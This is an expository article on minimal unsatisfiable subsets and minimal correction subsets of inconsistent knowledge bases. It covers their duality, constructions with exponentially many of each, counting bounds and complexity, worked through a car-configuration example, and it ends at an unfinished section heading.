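# Why inconsistent knowledge bases can have exponentially many minimal unsatisfiable and correction subsets, and what this means for listing explanations

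## What are minimal unsatisfiable subsets and minimal correction subsets?

A knowledge base is a finite set of constraints, such as rules, formulas or axioms, that should all hold at once. Examples include the rules for configuring a car together with a customer's wishes, or the description of a circuit together with readings from its outputs. If no possible situation satisfies every constraint, the knowledge base is inconsistent. Most solvers (programs that test whether constraints can hold together) then return little more than "unsatisfiable", which does not help someone who has to fix the problem.

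A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Each MUS is one explanation of why the knowledge base is inconsistent. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a set of constraints whose removal makes the knowledge base consistent, where removing only some of them would not be enough. A knowledge base can have several of each, and in bad cases exponentially many in the number of constraints.

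### A six-clause example

The definitions apply to constraints of any type, but propositional logic is the simplest place to see them at work. Its variables, x1, x2 and so on, are each either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation ("not x1"). A clause is a single literal or several with "or" between them, and it holds when at least one of its literals is true. A truth assignment fixes a value for every variable. A set of clauses is satisfiable, or consistent, if some assignment makes all of them hold together. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, work with these six:

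- C1: x1
- C2: not x1
- C3: not x1 or x2
- C4: not x2
- C5: not x1 or x3
- C6: not x3

Suppose the clauses describe a car order, where x1 means that the car has a tow bar, x2 that it has the large battery, and x3 that it has stiff springs. C1 is the customer's wish for a tow bar, and C2 is a rule that this model cannot have one. C3, "not x1 or x2", fails only when x1 is true and x2 is false, so it means that a tow bar requires the large battery. Similarly, C5 means that a tow bar requires stiff springs. In C4 the customer refuses the large battery, and in C6 the stiff springs. The six clauses are inconsistent, since C1 and C2 already contradict each other.

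Nearly everything below depends on a property of consistency usually called monotonicity. Removing constraints never makes a consistent set inconsistent, and adding constraints never makes an inconsistent set consistent. Both facts hold because an assignment that satisfies a set of clauses also satisfies every subset of it. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (Marques-Silva and Janota, 2014) lists both as well-known.

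### Conflicts, corrections and what remains

The example has three MUSes:

- {C1, C2}
- {C1, C3, C4}
- {C1, C5, C6}

The set {C1, C3, C4} is inconsistent because C1 requires x1 to be true, C3 then requires x2 to be true, and C4 requires x2 to be false. Every member is necessary to the conflict, since removing any one leaves a consistent set. Without C1, setting x1 and x2 to false satisfies the other two constraints. Without C3, setting x1 to true and x2 to false satisfies them, and without C4, setting both to true does. Testing the removal of single constraints is enough because, by monotonicity, every subset of a consistent set is also consistent.

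In the car order, this MUS is the explanation "you want a tow bar, a tow bar needs the large battery, and you refused the large battery". This explanation is correct but incomplete. If the customer accepts the battery, the order still fails because the conflicts {C1, C2} and {C1, C5, C6} remain. Liffiton and Sakallah compare this to a sieve, where pointing to one hole does not fully explain why the sieve holds no water, and plugging that hole changes little.

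Removing an MCS resolves all the conflicts at once. The remaining constraints form a maximal satisfiable subset (MSS), a consistent set that becomes inconsistent if any removed constraint is added back. Each MCS is therefore paired with the MSS that is its complement. The example has five such pairs, and the last column gives an assignment that satisfies each MSS.

| MCS (removed) | MSS (kept) | x1, x2, x3 |
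|---|---|---|
| {C1} | {C2, C3, C4, C5, C6} | false, false, false |
| {C2, C3, C5} | {C1, C4, C6} | true, false, false |
| {C2, C3, C6} | {C1, C4, C5} | true, false, true |
| {C2, C4, C5} | {C1, C3, C6} | true, true, false |
| {C2, C4, C6} | {C1, C3, C5} | true, true, true |

Removing {C2, C4, C5} restores consistency because the assignment in its row satisfies the remaining clauses, C1, C3 and C6. The set is minimal because putting back any one of its clauses creates a conflict. C2 contradicts C1, C4 completes the conflict {C1, C3, C4}, and C5 completes {C1, C5, C6}.

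A correction set is minimal if no other correction set is contained in it, so a minimal set need not be the smallest. {C1} has one member and the other four MCSes have three, but all five are minimal. Finding an MCS with the fewest members is a separate optimisation problem called MaxSAT, in which the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The smallest correction is not always the one people want. In the car order, it means giving up the tow bar, which may have been the reason for the purchase.

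Often some constraints cannot be removed. These are called hard constraints, and only the remaining soft constraints may appear in a MUS or an MCS. "Consistent" then means "consistent together with the hard constraints". If the manufacturer's rules C2, C3 and C5 are hard, C1 alone conflicts with them, so {C1} is the only MUS and the only MCS, and the customer has to do without the tow bar. If instead only C1 is hard, the MUSes become {C2}, {C3, C4} and {C5, C6}, and the four three-member MCSes remain, but {C1} is no longer an MCS. The hard constraints must be consistent among themselves. If they are not, the only MUS is the empty set and no removal of soft constraints helps, as Belov and Marques-Silva (2012) point out in *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic*.

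### Each collection determines the other

Any correction has to break every conflict, so an MCS must contain at least one member of each MUS. In the example, C1 belongs to all three MUSes, so removing it alone is a correction. A minimal correction that leaves C1 in place must remove C2, one of C3 and C4, and one of C5 and C6. This gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities, which are the other four rows of the table.

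The general result uses the idea of a hitting set. Given a collection of sets, a hitting set shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it also does so. For the collection {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, both {4} and {1, 2} are minimal hitting sets, while {1, 2, 3} is a hitting set but not a minimal one. The hitting-set duality theorem has two parts:

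1. The MCSes of a knowledge base are the minimal hitting sets of its MUSes.
2. The MUSes of a knowledge base are the minimal hitting sets of its MCSes.

The proof uses two facts about an inconsistent knowledge base K. First, a subset of K is inconsistent exactly when it contains a MUS. Any subset that contains a MUS is inconsistent by monotonicity. Conversely, given an inconsistent subset, one can keep deleting members as long as the remaining set is inconsistent. Because the subset is finite, this process stops, and the remaining set is a MUS. Second, a subset of K is consistent exactly when it is contained in an MSS. The argument is the same, except that one adds members of K as long as the set stays consistent.

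For part 1, let R be any set of constraints from K. Removing R restores consistency exactly when the remaining constraints contain no MUS, which happens exactly when every MUS has a member in R. So the sets whose removal restores consistency are exactly the hitting sets of the MUSes. The MCSes are the minimal sets whose removal restores consistency, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes.

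For part 2, a set U of constraints from K is inconsistent exactly when no MSS contains it. Since each MSS is everything outside some MCS, this happens exactly when U shares a member with every MCS. So the inconsistent subsets of K are the hitting sets of the MCSes, and the minimal inconsistent subsets, the MUSes, are the minimal hitting sets.

There is a mechanical way to carry out the conversion on paper, though an inefficient one. Liffiton and Sakallah write each MUS as a sum of alternatives and multiply out, as in school algebra:

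(C1 or C2) and (C1 or C3 or C4) and (C1 or C5 or C6)

Choosing one clause from each bracket gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 products. Fourteen of them include C1 and reduce to the single MCS {C1}. The other four are the MCSes without C1. Similarly, choosing one clause from each of the five MCSes gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 products, which reduce to the three MUSes.

Belov and Marques-Silva give a longer proof of the theorem, using a lemma that is also useful on its own. Every member of a minimal hitting set is the only member that hits some set in the collection; otherwise it could be removed. For an MCS, this means that each constraint in it is the only one that breaks some MUS. In {C2, C3, C5}, only C2 breaks {C1, C2}, only C3 breaks {C1, C3, C4}, and only C5 breaks {C1, C5, C6}. Therefore, a constraint belongs to some MCS exactly when it belongs to some MUS.

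The complete list of MUSes determines the complete list of MCSes, and vice versa, so Liffiton and Sakallah describe them as different encodings of the same information. Which encoding is more convenient depends on the purpose. In a system for locating faults in hardware designs, the MCSes were directly the answers they wanted. In another system, which verifies hardware by refining a simplified model of it, the refinement step required the MUSes, and the MCSes were of no direct use.

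### A theorem with many discoverers

Researchers usually trace the result to the diagnosis of faulty machines. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) treated the description of a system and an observation of its behaviour as hard constraints, and the assumptions that each component works as soft constraints. One of his examples is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, the total is two, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1, but the circuit outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0.

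The wrong sum digit shows that the two exclusive-or gates, X1 and X2, cannot both be working. The wrong carry digit shows that X1, the and-gate A2 and the or-gate O1 cannot all be working. Reiter used these two minimal conflicts, {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}, to obtain three diagnoses: {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. The fifth gate, A1, is in neither conflict, so it is in no diagnosis. His theorem is part 1 of the duality, stated in terms of diagnosis. Reiter noted that de Kleer and Williams had independently reached the same characterisation less formally.

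Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* that the procedure Reiter built on the theorem could discard some diagnoses when pruning the search. They corrected the procedure, and the theorem itself was unaffected.

Part 2 reached the diagnosis literature much later, in 2012, when *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis*, by Stern, Kalech and colleagues, presented it as an extension of Reiter's theory. Constraint researchers already knew both parts by then. Liffiton and Sakallah credit three groups with noticing the connection independently. Bailey and Stuckey were explaining type errors in programs. Birnbaum and Lozinskii were studying reasoning with contradictory information, the subject of their *Consistent subsets of inconsistent systems* (2003). Liffiton and other co-authors were working on scheduling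 constraints.

The underlying mathematics predates all of these. Edmonds and Fulkerson (1970), in *Bottleneck Extrema*, studied families of sets in which no set contains another, which is true of the MUSes of any knowledge base. They defined the blocker of such a family as the collection of its minimal hitting sets, and proved that the blocker of the blocker is the original family. So once Reiter had shown that diagnoses form the blocker of the minimal conflicts, it followed that the minimal conflicts form the blocker of the diagnoses. In terms of constraints, their proof relies on the fact that however one divides the constraints into a set to keep and a set to drop, either the first contains a MUS or the second contains an MCS, but not both.

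Slaney remarks in *Set-theoretic duality* that everyone somehow knows the theorem, yet it surprises people in each new application and someone proves it again. Differences in vocabulary are probably part of the reason. In diagnosis and product configuration, a MUS is called a minimal conflict (or conflict set) and an MCS a minimal diagnosis. In work on debugging ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a subject such as anatomy, a MUS is a justification and an MCS is a repair, though some papers use "repair" for the axioms that remain after the MCS is removed. In linear programming, a MUS is an irreducible infeasible subsystem, or IIS.

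The meaning of "knowledge base" also varies. *FastDiagP* (2023), a paper on configuration, uses the term only for the hard constraints c0 to c9 and treats the user's requirements c10 to c13 as a separate, soft set. The minimal diagnoses there are {c10, c12}, {c10, c13}, {c11, c12} and {c11, c13}. By part 2 of the theorem, the minimal conflicts must be {c10, c11} and {c12, c13}.

### Finding one of each

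A single MUS is easy to find with a solver. The simplest method, deletion, starts with the whole knowledge base, or any inconsistent part of it, and goes through the constraints one by one. It permanently deletes a constraint if the solver finds that the current set would still be inconsistent without it, and keeps it otherwise. In *Enumerating Infeasibility*, Liffiton and Malik (2013) call the step from an inconsistent set to a MUS "shrink", and they allow any method of extracting a single MUS to be used for it.

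On the six clauses, in order, the run goes as follows:

1. Without C1, the other five are consistent. Keep C1.
2. Without C2, the rest is still inconsistent. Delete C2.
3. Without C3, the remaining {C1, C4, C5, C6} is inconsistent. Delete C3.
4. Without C4, {C1, C5, C6} is inconsistent. Delete C4.
5. Without C5, {C1, C6} is consistent. Keep C5.
6. Without C6, {C1, C5} is consistent. Keep C6.

The result is the MUS {C1, C5, C6}, found with six consistency checks, one per constraint. No constraint needs to be checked again, because removing other constraints can't make an indispensable one dispensable. C1, for example, was indispensable when the current set was large, and by monotonicity it stays indispensable as the set shrinks.

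The opposite procedure, "grow", produces an MSS. It starts with a consistent set, which may be empty, and checks the remaining constraints one at a time, adding each one that keeps the set consistent. If it starts with the empty set and checks C1 to C6 in order, it accepts C1, C3 and C5, which form the MSS {C1, C3, C5}, and rejects the other three, which form the MCS {C2, C4, C6}. This also takes one check per constraint, and no decision needs revising, because a constraint that is inconsistent with a set is also inconsistent with any larger set that contains it.

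The two procedures are instances of a single scheme. Marques-Silva and Janota treat both tasks as the search for a minimal set with a monotone property, meaning one that a set keeps when members are added. For a MUS the property is "this set is inconsistent", and for an MCS it is "removing this set restores consistency". Marques-Silva and Janota show that many other problems in logic can be expressed in the same way and solved with a number of solver calls polynomial in the size of the input.

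Finding one explanation is therefore not much harder than running a solver, but the solver itself can be slow. Deciding whether a set of clauses is satisfiable is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input, although modern solvers can handle many large ones. In full first-order logic, as Reiter acknowledged, no procedure decides consistency in every case, so a diagnostic method of this kind needs a setting where consistency is decidable, such as digital circuits.

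The order in which the deletion procedure tests the constraints determines which MUS it returns. Testing from C6 back to C1 returns {C1, C2}, and the procedure will return any given MUS if it tests the constraints outside that MUS first. But trying one order after another is a poor way to find them all. The six clauses have 720 orders and only three MUSes, so most runs would return a MUS already found, and such a run doesn't show whether any others remain.

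## How many can a knowledge base have?

The six clauses of the car order have three MUSes and five MCSes. A set of n constraints has 2^n subsets (64 for the car order), but neither the MUSes nor the MCSes can include all of them. No MUS or MCS can contain another of the same kind, because the larger set would not be minimal. Each collection is therefore an antichain, a collection of sets in which none contains another, so neither count can exceed the size of the largest antichain of subsets of n elements.

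Sperner proved in 1928 that an antichain of subsets of an n-element set has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) members, where C(n, k) is the number of k-member subsets and ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. The subsets of size ⌊n/2⌋ form an antichain that reaches this bound. Bendík (2020), in *Minimal Sets over a Monotone Predicate*, applies the bound to both MUSes and MSSes. It also holds for MCSes, since they correspond one-to-one with MSSes. For six constraints, the bound is 20.

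### Why there cannot be more

Erdős and Kleitman's survey *Extremal problems among subsets of a set* (1974) includes a short proof by Lubell. The proof amounts to counting the orders in which one can write down the constraints.

1. There are n! orders of n constraints.
2. Take a MUS with k members. Its members fill the first k places in k!(n−k)! of the orders, since one can arrange them among themselves in k! ways and the other constraints in (n−k)! ways.
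3. No order can begin with two different MUSes in this sense. The first few constraints of an order are always contained in any longer opening stretch of it, so one MUS would contain the other.
4. Adding up k!(n−k)! over all the MUSes therefore counts no order twice, and the sum is at most n!.

Dividing by n! turns each MUS U with |U| members into a fraction:

1/C(n, |U1|) + 1/C(n, |U2|) + … ≤ 1

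This is the LYM inequality (for Lubell, Yamamoto and Meshalkin), and it implies Sperner's theorem. C(n, k) is never larger than C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), so every fraction is at least 1/C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), and more than C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) of them would add up to more than 1. The argument uses only the fact that no MUS contains another. No MCS contains another either, so the same bound holds for MCSes.

In the six-clause example, the clauses of {C1, C2} come first in 2! × 4! = 48 of the 720 orders, and those of each of the two larger MUSes come first in 36. The total is 120 orders, a sixth of the 720, so the example has far fewer MUSes than the bound allows.

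For large n, the upper bound is close to 2^n divided by the square root of πn/2. At n = 20, this formula gives about 187,000, and the exact bound is 184,756, out of roughly a million subsets. The antichain condition therefore rules out most subsets but barely slows the growth, since going from 20 constraints to 21 nearly doubles the bound, to 352,716.

### A knowledge base that reaches the ceiling

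Suppose a customer asks for n electrical extras, but the car's wiring can supply only k−1 of them. Each extra i has a soft constraint, "xi is true", and the hard constraint is "at most k−1 of the variables are true". A set of soft constraints conflicts with the hard constraint exactly when it has k or more members, so the MUSes are all the subsets of k soft constraints. A correction must leave at most k−1 soft constraints in place, so the MCSes are all the subsets of n−k+1 soft constraints.

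With six extras and wiring for two (n = 6, k = 3), there are C(6, 3) = 20 MUSes, the maximum for n = 6, and C(6, 4) = 15 MCSes. With 20 extras and wiring for nine (n = 20, k = 10), there are C(20, 10) = 184,756 MUSes and C(20, 11) = 167,960 MCSes. A salesperson could explain the problem by saying "you want 20 extras and the car can take nine", but a complete list of minimal explanations would include all 184,756 MUSes. Classifiers that decide by majority vote have the same threshold structure.

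The example also works without a hard constraint if each wish is replaced by the formula "xi is true, and at most k−1 of the variables are true". Any non-empty set of these formulas implies the limit, so the consistent sets are still those with fewer than k members, and both counts stay the same. The formulas can also be short. Liffiton and Sakallah mention a way to write an "at most" constraint as fewer than 7n clauses with some auxiliary variables.

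Allowing each constraint to be a whole formula, not just one clause, does make a difference. With n = 3, the maximum is three MUSes, and reaching it with k = 2 requires three constraints that contradict each other in pairs. Two clauses contradict each other only if one is a variable and the other is its negation, so no three clauses can contradict each other in pairs.

A similar construction makes any antichain of non-empty sets the MUSes of some knowledge base. For each set in the antichain, it adds the hard constraint that the set's variables are not all true, then builds these constraints into the formulas as before. Any collection of sets of size ⌊n/2⌋ is an antichain, so the number of MUSes can be anything from zero to the maximum, C(n, ⌊n/2⌋). Thimm finds the same range in *On the Expressivity of Inconsistency Measures*, which studies how many different values an inconsistency measure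 can take. An inconsistency measure is a function that grades how inconsistent a knowledge base is, and one simple measure is the number of MUSes. Over knowledge bases of at most n formulas, this measure can take C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + 1 different values.

A knowledge base can have the maximum number of both MUSes and MCSes when n is odd, but not when n is even. If n = 2k−1, then n−k+1 equals k, so the MUSes and MCSes are the same sets. For example, five extras with wiring for two give ten of each. The LYM inequality becomes an equality only when the antichain consists of all the subsets of one size, so for even n, a knowledge base with the maximum number of MUSes must have all the (n/2)-member subsets as its MUSes. Each MCS then has one more member than each MUS, and there are slightly fewer MCSes, as with the 184,756 MUSes and 167,960 MCSes for n = 20.

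### Few conflicts, many corrections

The two counts can also differ greatly. For example, a knowledge base that consists of the clauses "x" and "not x" for each of m variables has m MUSes, one per variable. It has 2^m MCSes, because a minimal correction removes one clause from each pair and the choices are independent.

This pattern is common in databases. Chomicki and Marcinkowski, in *On the Computational Complexity of Consistent Query Answers*, use a table in which every name should have a single address but Brown has two, 115 Klein and 120 Maple. Deleting either row repairs the table. They also give a family of tables with 2n rows and 2^n repairs (here meaning MSSes), and conclude that one cannot answer queries by going through all the repairs. If 100 people have two addresses each, someone could read the 100 conflicts in an afternoon, but there are 2^100 minimal corrections, about 10^30.

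Conflicts of three members do slightly more damage. The clauses "x", "not x or y" and "not y" form a MUS, and a correction can remove any one of the three. If n constraints fall into n/3 such triples with no variables in common, there are n/3 MUSes and 3^(n/3) MCSes. For n = 30:

- 15 disjoint pairs have 2^15 = 32,768 MCSes.
- 10 disjoint triples have 3^10 = 59,049 MCSes.
- 6 disjoint groups of five have 5^6 = 15,625 MCSes.

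Groups of three produce the most corrections because s^(1/s), the growth per constraint for groups of size s, is largest among whole numbers at s = 3. For n = 30, ten such conflicts have 59,049 corrections, which is already an awkward number. The Sperner ceiling is C(30, 15) = 155,117,520, more than 2,600 times as many, so disjoint conflicts are far from the worst possible case.

The number 3^(n/3) is also the most MCSes that n constraints can have when every conflict is between just two of them, as with the addresses, and n is a multiple of three. An example with this many is n/3 people with three different addresses each. Any two of a person's addresses conflict, and a repair keeps one of the three, so there are n MUSes and 3^(n/3) MCSes. Wood (2011), in *On the number of maximal independent sets in a graph*, gives a new proof that this is the maximum and credits the result to two teams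 working independently. Moon and Moser, in *On Cliques in Graphs*, studied cliques, which are groups of mutually joined nodes in a network that no further node can enlarge. If one joins two constraints whenever they are compatible, the cliques are the MSSes. Miller and Muller, in *A Problem of Maximum Consistent Subsets*, an IBM research report, posed the problem in nearly the terms used here. They asked for the largest antichain in which a set fits inside some member whenever each pair of its elements does. The MSSes have this property when all conflicts are pairs.

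When two databases that are each consistent on their own are merged, and every conflict is a pair with one row from each, the maximum number of minimal correction subsets falls only to 2^(n/2), as *Bounding the Number of Minimal Transversals in Tripartite 3-Uniform Hypergraphs* (2018) notes. Disjoint pairs reach this bound. The bound holds because the choice of which rows to delete from the smaller database determines the rest. By minimality, the rows to delete from the larger database are exactly those that contradict a row kept from the smaller one. The smaller database has at most n/2 rows, and so at most 2^(n/2) subsets.

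### Few corrections, many conflicts

For the opposite imbalance, picture a chain of conclusions from p0 to pm with two alternative routes at every step. The clauses are:

- p0
- for each step i from 1 to m, "not p(i−1) or qi" and "not qi or pi", which lead from p(i−1) to pi by way of qi
- for each step, "not p(i−1) or ri" and "not ri or pi", which do the same by way of ri
- not pm

The knowledge base has 4m + 2 clauses. They are inconsistent because p0 is true, each step makes the next variable in the chain true, and the last clause requires the final variable to be false. One route per step is enough for the contradiction, so each MUS consists of the first clause, the last clause and the two clauses of one route at each step. The routes can be chosen in 2^m ways, which gives 2^m MUSes.

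A correction has to break the chain. It can remove the first clause or the last one. Otherwise it must block both routes at some step, because the contradiction survives if every step has a route left. Blocking both routes means removing one of the two clauses on each, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities per step. So there are 4m + 2 MCSes, as many as there are clauses.

For m = 10, the knowledge base has 42 clauses, 42 MCSes and 1,024 MUSes with 22 clauses each. For m = 100, it has 402 clauses, 402 MCSes and 2^100 MUSes. Printing all of these MUSes at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. There are far more MUSes than MCSes because a conflict must pass through every step, so the numbers of routes at each step are multiplied, whereas one break is enough to stop the chain, so the numbers of ways to break it are only added.

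The medical ontology SNOMED once implied that amputating a finger is a kind of amputating an arm, and correcting this meant finding the responsible axioms among more than 350,000. Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn, in *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, studied how to compute all the minimal sets of axioms that lead to such a conclusion. If we add the hard constraint that the conclusion is false, these sets are MUSes. Their example uses three axioms per step: every B(i−1) is both a Pi and a Qi, every Pi is a Bi, and every Qi is a Bi. With m steps, the 3m axioms give 2^m minimal reasons why every B0 is a Bm. A minimal correction removes either the first axiom of one step or both of the others, so there are only 2m MCSes. With ten steps, 30 axioms have 1,024 minimal explanations and 20 minimal corrections.

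A knowledge base can have exponentially many MUSes even when its consistency is easy to check. In the two-route chain, no clause has more than two literals, and a solver can check the consistency of such clauses in linear time. Kullmann and Clewer (2026), in *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs*, sort the structurally simplest conflicts among these clauses into four families. In one family, each MUS contains two single-literal clauses, which are either "x" and "not x" or are connected by a chain of implications from one to the negation of the other. Every MUS of the two-route chain belongs to this family. Reasoning with the axioms of Baader and colleagues also takes polynomial time. Listing all the MUSes still takes exponential time in both examples, because there are exponentially many to write down.

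Conversely, a knowledge base can be hard to check yet have very few explanations. If the whole knowledge base is an MUS, it has no other MUS, and its MCSes are the n subsets with one member each, however long a solver takes to show that it is inconsistent.

Careless maintenance can produce exponentially many MUSes. Suppose merging two rule books leaves each of the s constraints in a single large conflict stated twice, in different wording. A conflict needs one version of each constraint, so there are 2^s MUSes. A correction has to remove both versions of some constraint, so there are s MCSes. These counts are the reverse of those for s disjoint contradictory pairs, which have s MUSes and 2^s MCSes. Restating a rule adds a formula but no variable, which is one reason the number of variables doesn't limit the number of MUSes. In Thimm's comparison, the number of MUSes can take infinitely many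 values when only the number of variables is restricted.

### Putting independent parts together

The disjoint pairs and triples are instances of a general rule. Combining two propositional knowledge bases that share no variables adds their numbers of MUSes and multiplies their numbers of MCSes.

The rule holds because an assignment for the combined knowledge base consists of an assignment for each part. A set of constraints is therefore consistent exactly when its constraints from each part are consistent on their own. If a set is inconsistent, its constraints from at least one part are already inconsistent, and a minimal inconsistent set contains no others, so every MUS lies entirely in one part. Removing a correction set must leave both parts consistent, and the set is minimal exactly when its constraints from each part form a minimal correction set for that part. Every MCS is therefore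 an MCS of one part combined with an MCS of the other. The rule also covers a consistent part, which has no MUSes and exactly one MCS, the empty set.

Suppose ten customers each place the six-clause order from the example for a separate car. The 60 clauses have 10 × 3 = 30 MUSes and 5^10 = 9,765,625 MCSes. Listing every MCS is unnecessary, since ten lists of five corrections, one per customer, hold the same information.

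Combining parts can also make both counts large. Together, the ten-step two-route chain and ten contradictory pairs have 62 clauses, each with at most two literals, but 1,024 + 10 = 1,034 MUSes and 42 × 1,024 = 43,008 MCSes.

### When every conflict is small

Short conflicts limit the number of MUSes. If no MUS has more than k members, and k is at most half of n, every fraction in the LYM inequality is at least 1/C(n, k), so there are at most C(n, k) MUSes. For fixed k, this bound is polynomial in n. With k = 3, the bound is 4,060 for 30 constraints and about 166 million for 1,000, far below 2^1000.

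There can, however, be 3^(n/3) MCSes, or about 1.4422^n, even when every conflict has only two members. In *Faster algorithms to enumerate hypergraph transversals*, Cochefert, Couturier and colleagues (2015) generalise the groups of three mutually conflicting constraints to blocks of 2k−1 constraints in which any k form a conflict. Each block is the wiring example with an odd number of constraints, where the MUSes and MCSes coincide. By the combination rule, the MUS counts of separate blocks add and their MCS counts multiply. For k = 3, a block has five constraints, ten MUSes and ten MCSes, so six blocks have 30 constraints, 60 MUSes and 10^6 MCSes.

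This gives about 1.5848^n MCSes for k = 3, 1.6618^n for k = 4 and 1.8253^n for k = 10. It is less clear whether other arrangements have more. For a simple upper bound when k = 3, pick any conflict {a, b, c} and split the MCSes into three groups: those that remove a, those that keep a and remove b, and those that keep a and b and remove c. These leave n−1, n−2 and n−3 constraints to decide, respectively, and repeating the split gives at most about 1.8393^n MCSes. Cochefert and colleagues lower this to 1.6755^n by dividing the cases more finely, and *Bounding the Number of Minimal Transversals in Tripartite 3-Uniform Hypergraphs* cites a bound of 1.6702^n. For large n, even this is considerably more than 1.5848^n.

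Splitting on conflicts also shows that when the MUSes are small and there are extremely many MCSes, almost all of the MCSes are large. Suppose that no MUS has more than k members. Any MCS with at most s members contains one of the k or fewer members of the first MUS. If removing that member leaves another MUS intact, the MCS also contains one of its members, and so on for at most s rounds. So there are at most k^s MCSes of this size, whatever the value of n. For example, if each MUS has three members, at most 27 MCSes have three members or fewer.

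By duality, if every MCS is small, the number of MCSes is limited in the same way, but the number of MUSes is not. In the two-route chain, for example, no MCS has more than two members.

The table compares the constructions with 30 soft constraints each.

| Knowledge base with 30 soft constraints | MUSes | MCSes |
|---|---|---|
| One conflict containing all 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 disjoint three-member conflicts | 10 | 59,049 |
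| 15 contradictory pairs | 15 | 32,768 |
| 10 groups of three, any two in conflict | 30 | 59,049 |
| 6 groups of five, any three in conflict | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| Two-route chain with 7 steps | 128 | 30 |
| Ontology axioms with 10 steps | 1,024 | 20 |
| One 15-member conflict, each constraint stated twice | 32,768 | 15 |
| 30 extras, wiring for 14 | 155,117,520 | 145,422,675 |

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

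All of these are constructions, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. The evidence from real instances is mixed. Liffiton and Sakallah found that their complete-listing algorithms ran quickly on many instances, but that the complete results for others were intractably large. Bendík also describes complete listing as often impractical for instances with many MUSes or MSSes, and one car-configuration instance has 2^127 MUSes.

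*Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* reports the first computation of all the justifications (MUSes) for every subclass relation that follows from SNOMED CT. A computer can thus list all the explanations for these relations in an ontology with hundreds of thousands of axioms, while 30 wishes and a wiring limit have 155 million explanations. The number of explanations depends less on the number of constraints than on how the conflicts overlap, in particular how many alternative routes lead to the same contradiction and how many separate contradictions need their own correction.

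## What can be learned about them without listing them all?

If a customer wants 30 electrical extras in a car with wiring for only 14, the request has 155 million minimal conflicts, but 30 consistency checks are enough to show that no extra is in all of them. Deciding whether a given constraint is in any minimal conflict can be much harder, and counting the minimal conflicts is harder still.

### Recognising a conflict and its members

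Testing whether a set of k constraints is a MUS takes at most k + 1 consistency checks. The set must be inconsistent, and each of the k sets with one constraint fewer must be consistent. Checking consistency is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. Here that evidence is a satisfying assignment. Checking inconsistency is in coNP, the class in which every "no" answer has such evidence. Problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition form the class D^P. Recognising a MUS is D^P-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Recognising an MCS is also in D^P, with the roles reversed, since the remaining constraints must be consistent and must become inconsistent when any removed constraint is put back.

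A constraint c is in every MUS exactly when the rest of the knowledge base is consistent. If the rest is consistent, it contains no MUS, so every MUS must include c. Otherwise, the rest contains a MUS without c. One consistency check per constraint therefore gives the intersection of all the MUSes. In the six-clause example, only removing C1 leaves a consistent set, so the intersection is {C1}.

This example can be solved with three checks instead of six. Many solvers return an inconsistent subset along with the answer "unsatisfiable", and Bendík and Meel (2020), in *Approximate Counting of Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, use these subsets to eliminate several constraints at once. Suppose the solver tests the clauses without C2 and returns {C1, C3, C4}. This set contains a MUS, so each clause outside it (C2, C5 and C6) is missing from at least one MUS. If the test without C3 then returns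 {C1, C2}, C3 and C4 are eliminated too. A third check, without C1, confirms that C1 is in every MUS.

A constraint c lies in *some* MUS if there is an inconsistent set W that becomes consistent when c is removed. W need not be minimal, because every MUS inside W must contain c. For example, {C1, C3, C4, C5} shows that C3 lies in some MUS. Finding W is the difficult part. Testing whether c lies in the intersection of all MUSes only requires checking the largest set without c, because if that set is consistent, so are all its subsets. No single set is enough in the search for W, because removing constraints from W may make it consistent, and adding constraints may create a conflict that does not involve c. For instance, adding C2 to the set above creates a conflict without C3, because C1 and C2 contradict each other.

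Answering "no" requires ruling out every candidate for W. Suppose the manufacturer adds a rule C7, "x1 or not x2", which makes the large battery available only with a tow bar. C7 shares variables with the other clauses but is in no MUS. If C7 were necessary to some inconsistent W, some assignment would satisfy the rest of W and violate C7. That assignment would make x1 false and x2 true, which violates C1 and C4, so W could contain at most C2, C3, C5, C6 and C7. Setting all three variables to false satisfies all five clauses, so W would be consistent. Only one pair of values for x1 and x2 violates C7, but with hundreds of other variables there can be exponentially many assignments to consider, each with its own consistency check.

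Problems of this form belong to the class Σ2. A "yes" answer still has short evidence, here W and an assignment that satisfies W without c, but checking the evidence includes a coNP question, whether W is inconsistent. Deciding membership in some MUS is Σ2-complete, and most complexity theorists believe that Σ2 contains harder problems than NP or D^P. Finding W can be hard even when checking consistency is easy. *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases* (2021) studies a simple rule language in which consistency can be decided in polynomial time, but deciding whether a rule is in some minimal conflict is NP-complete.

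Computing the union of all the MUSes means answering this question for each constraint that no known MUS contains. Bendík and Meel report that an earlier algorithm for the union often failed to finish even on relatively small inputs. They start from a set that is certain to include the union. If some variables can take values that satisfy every clause in which they occur, none of those clauses is in a MUS. If a MUS did contain any of them, its other clauses would be consistent, and adding the chosen values would satisfy the whole MUS. Deleting all such clauses leaves the lean kernel, which can be larger than the union. In the car order, for example, it still includes C7, because no choice of values for one or more of the three variables satisfies every clause in which those variables occur.

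### How hard is it to count them?

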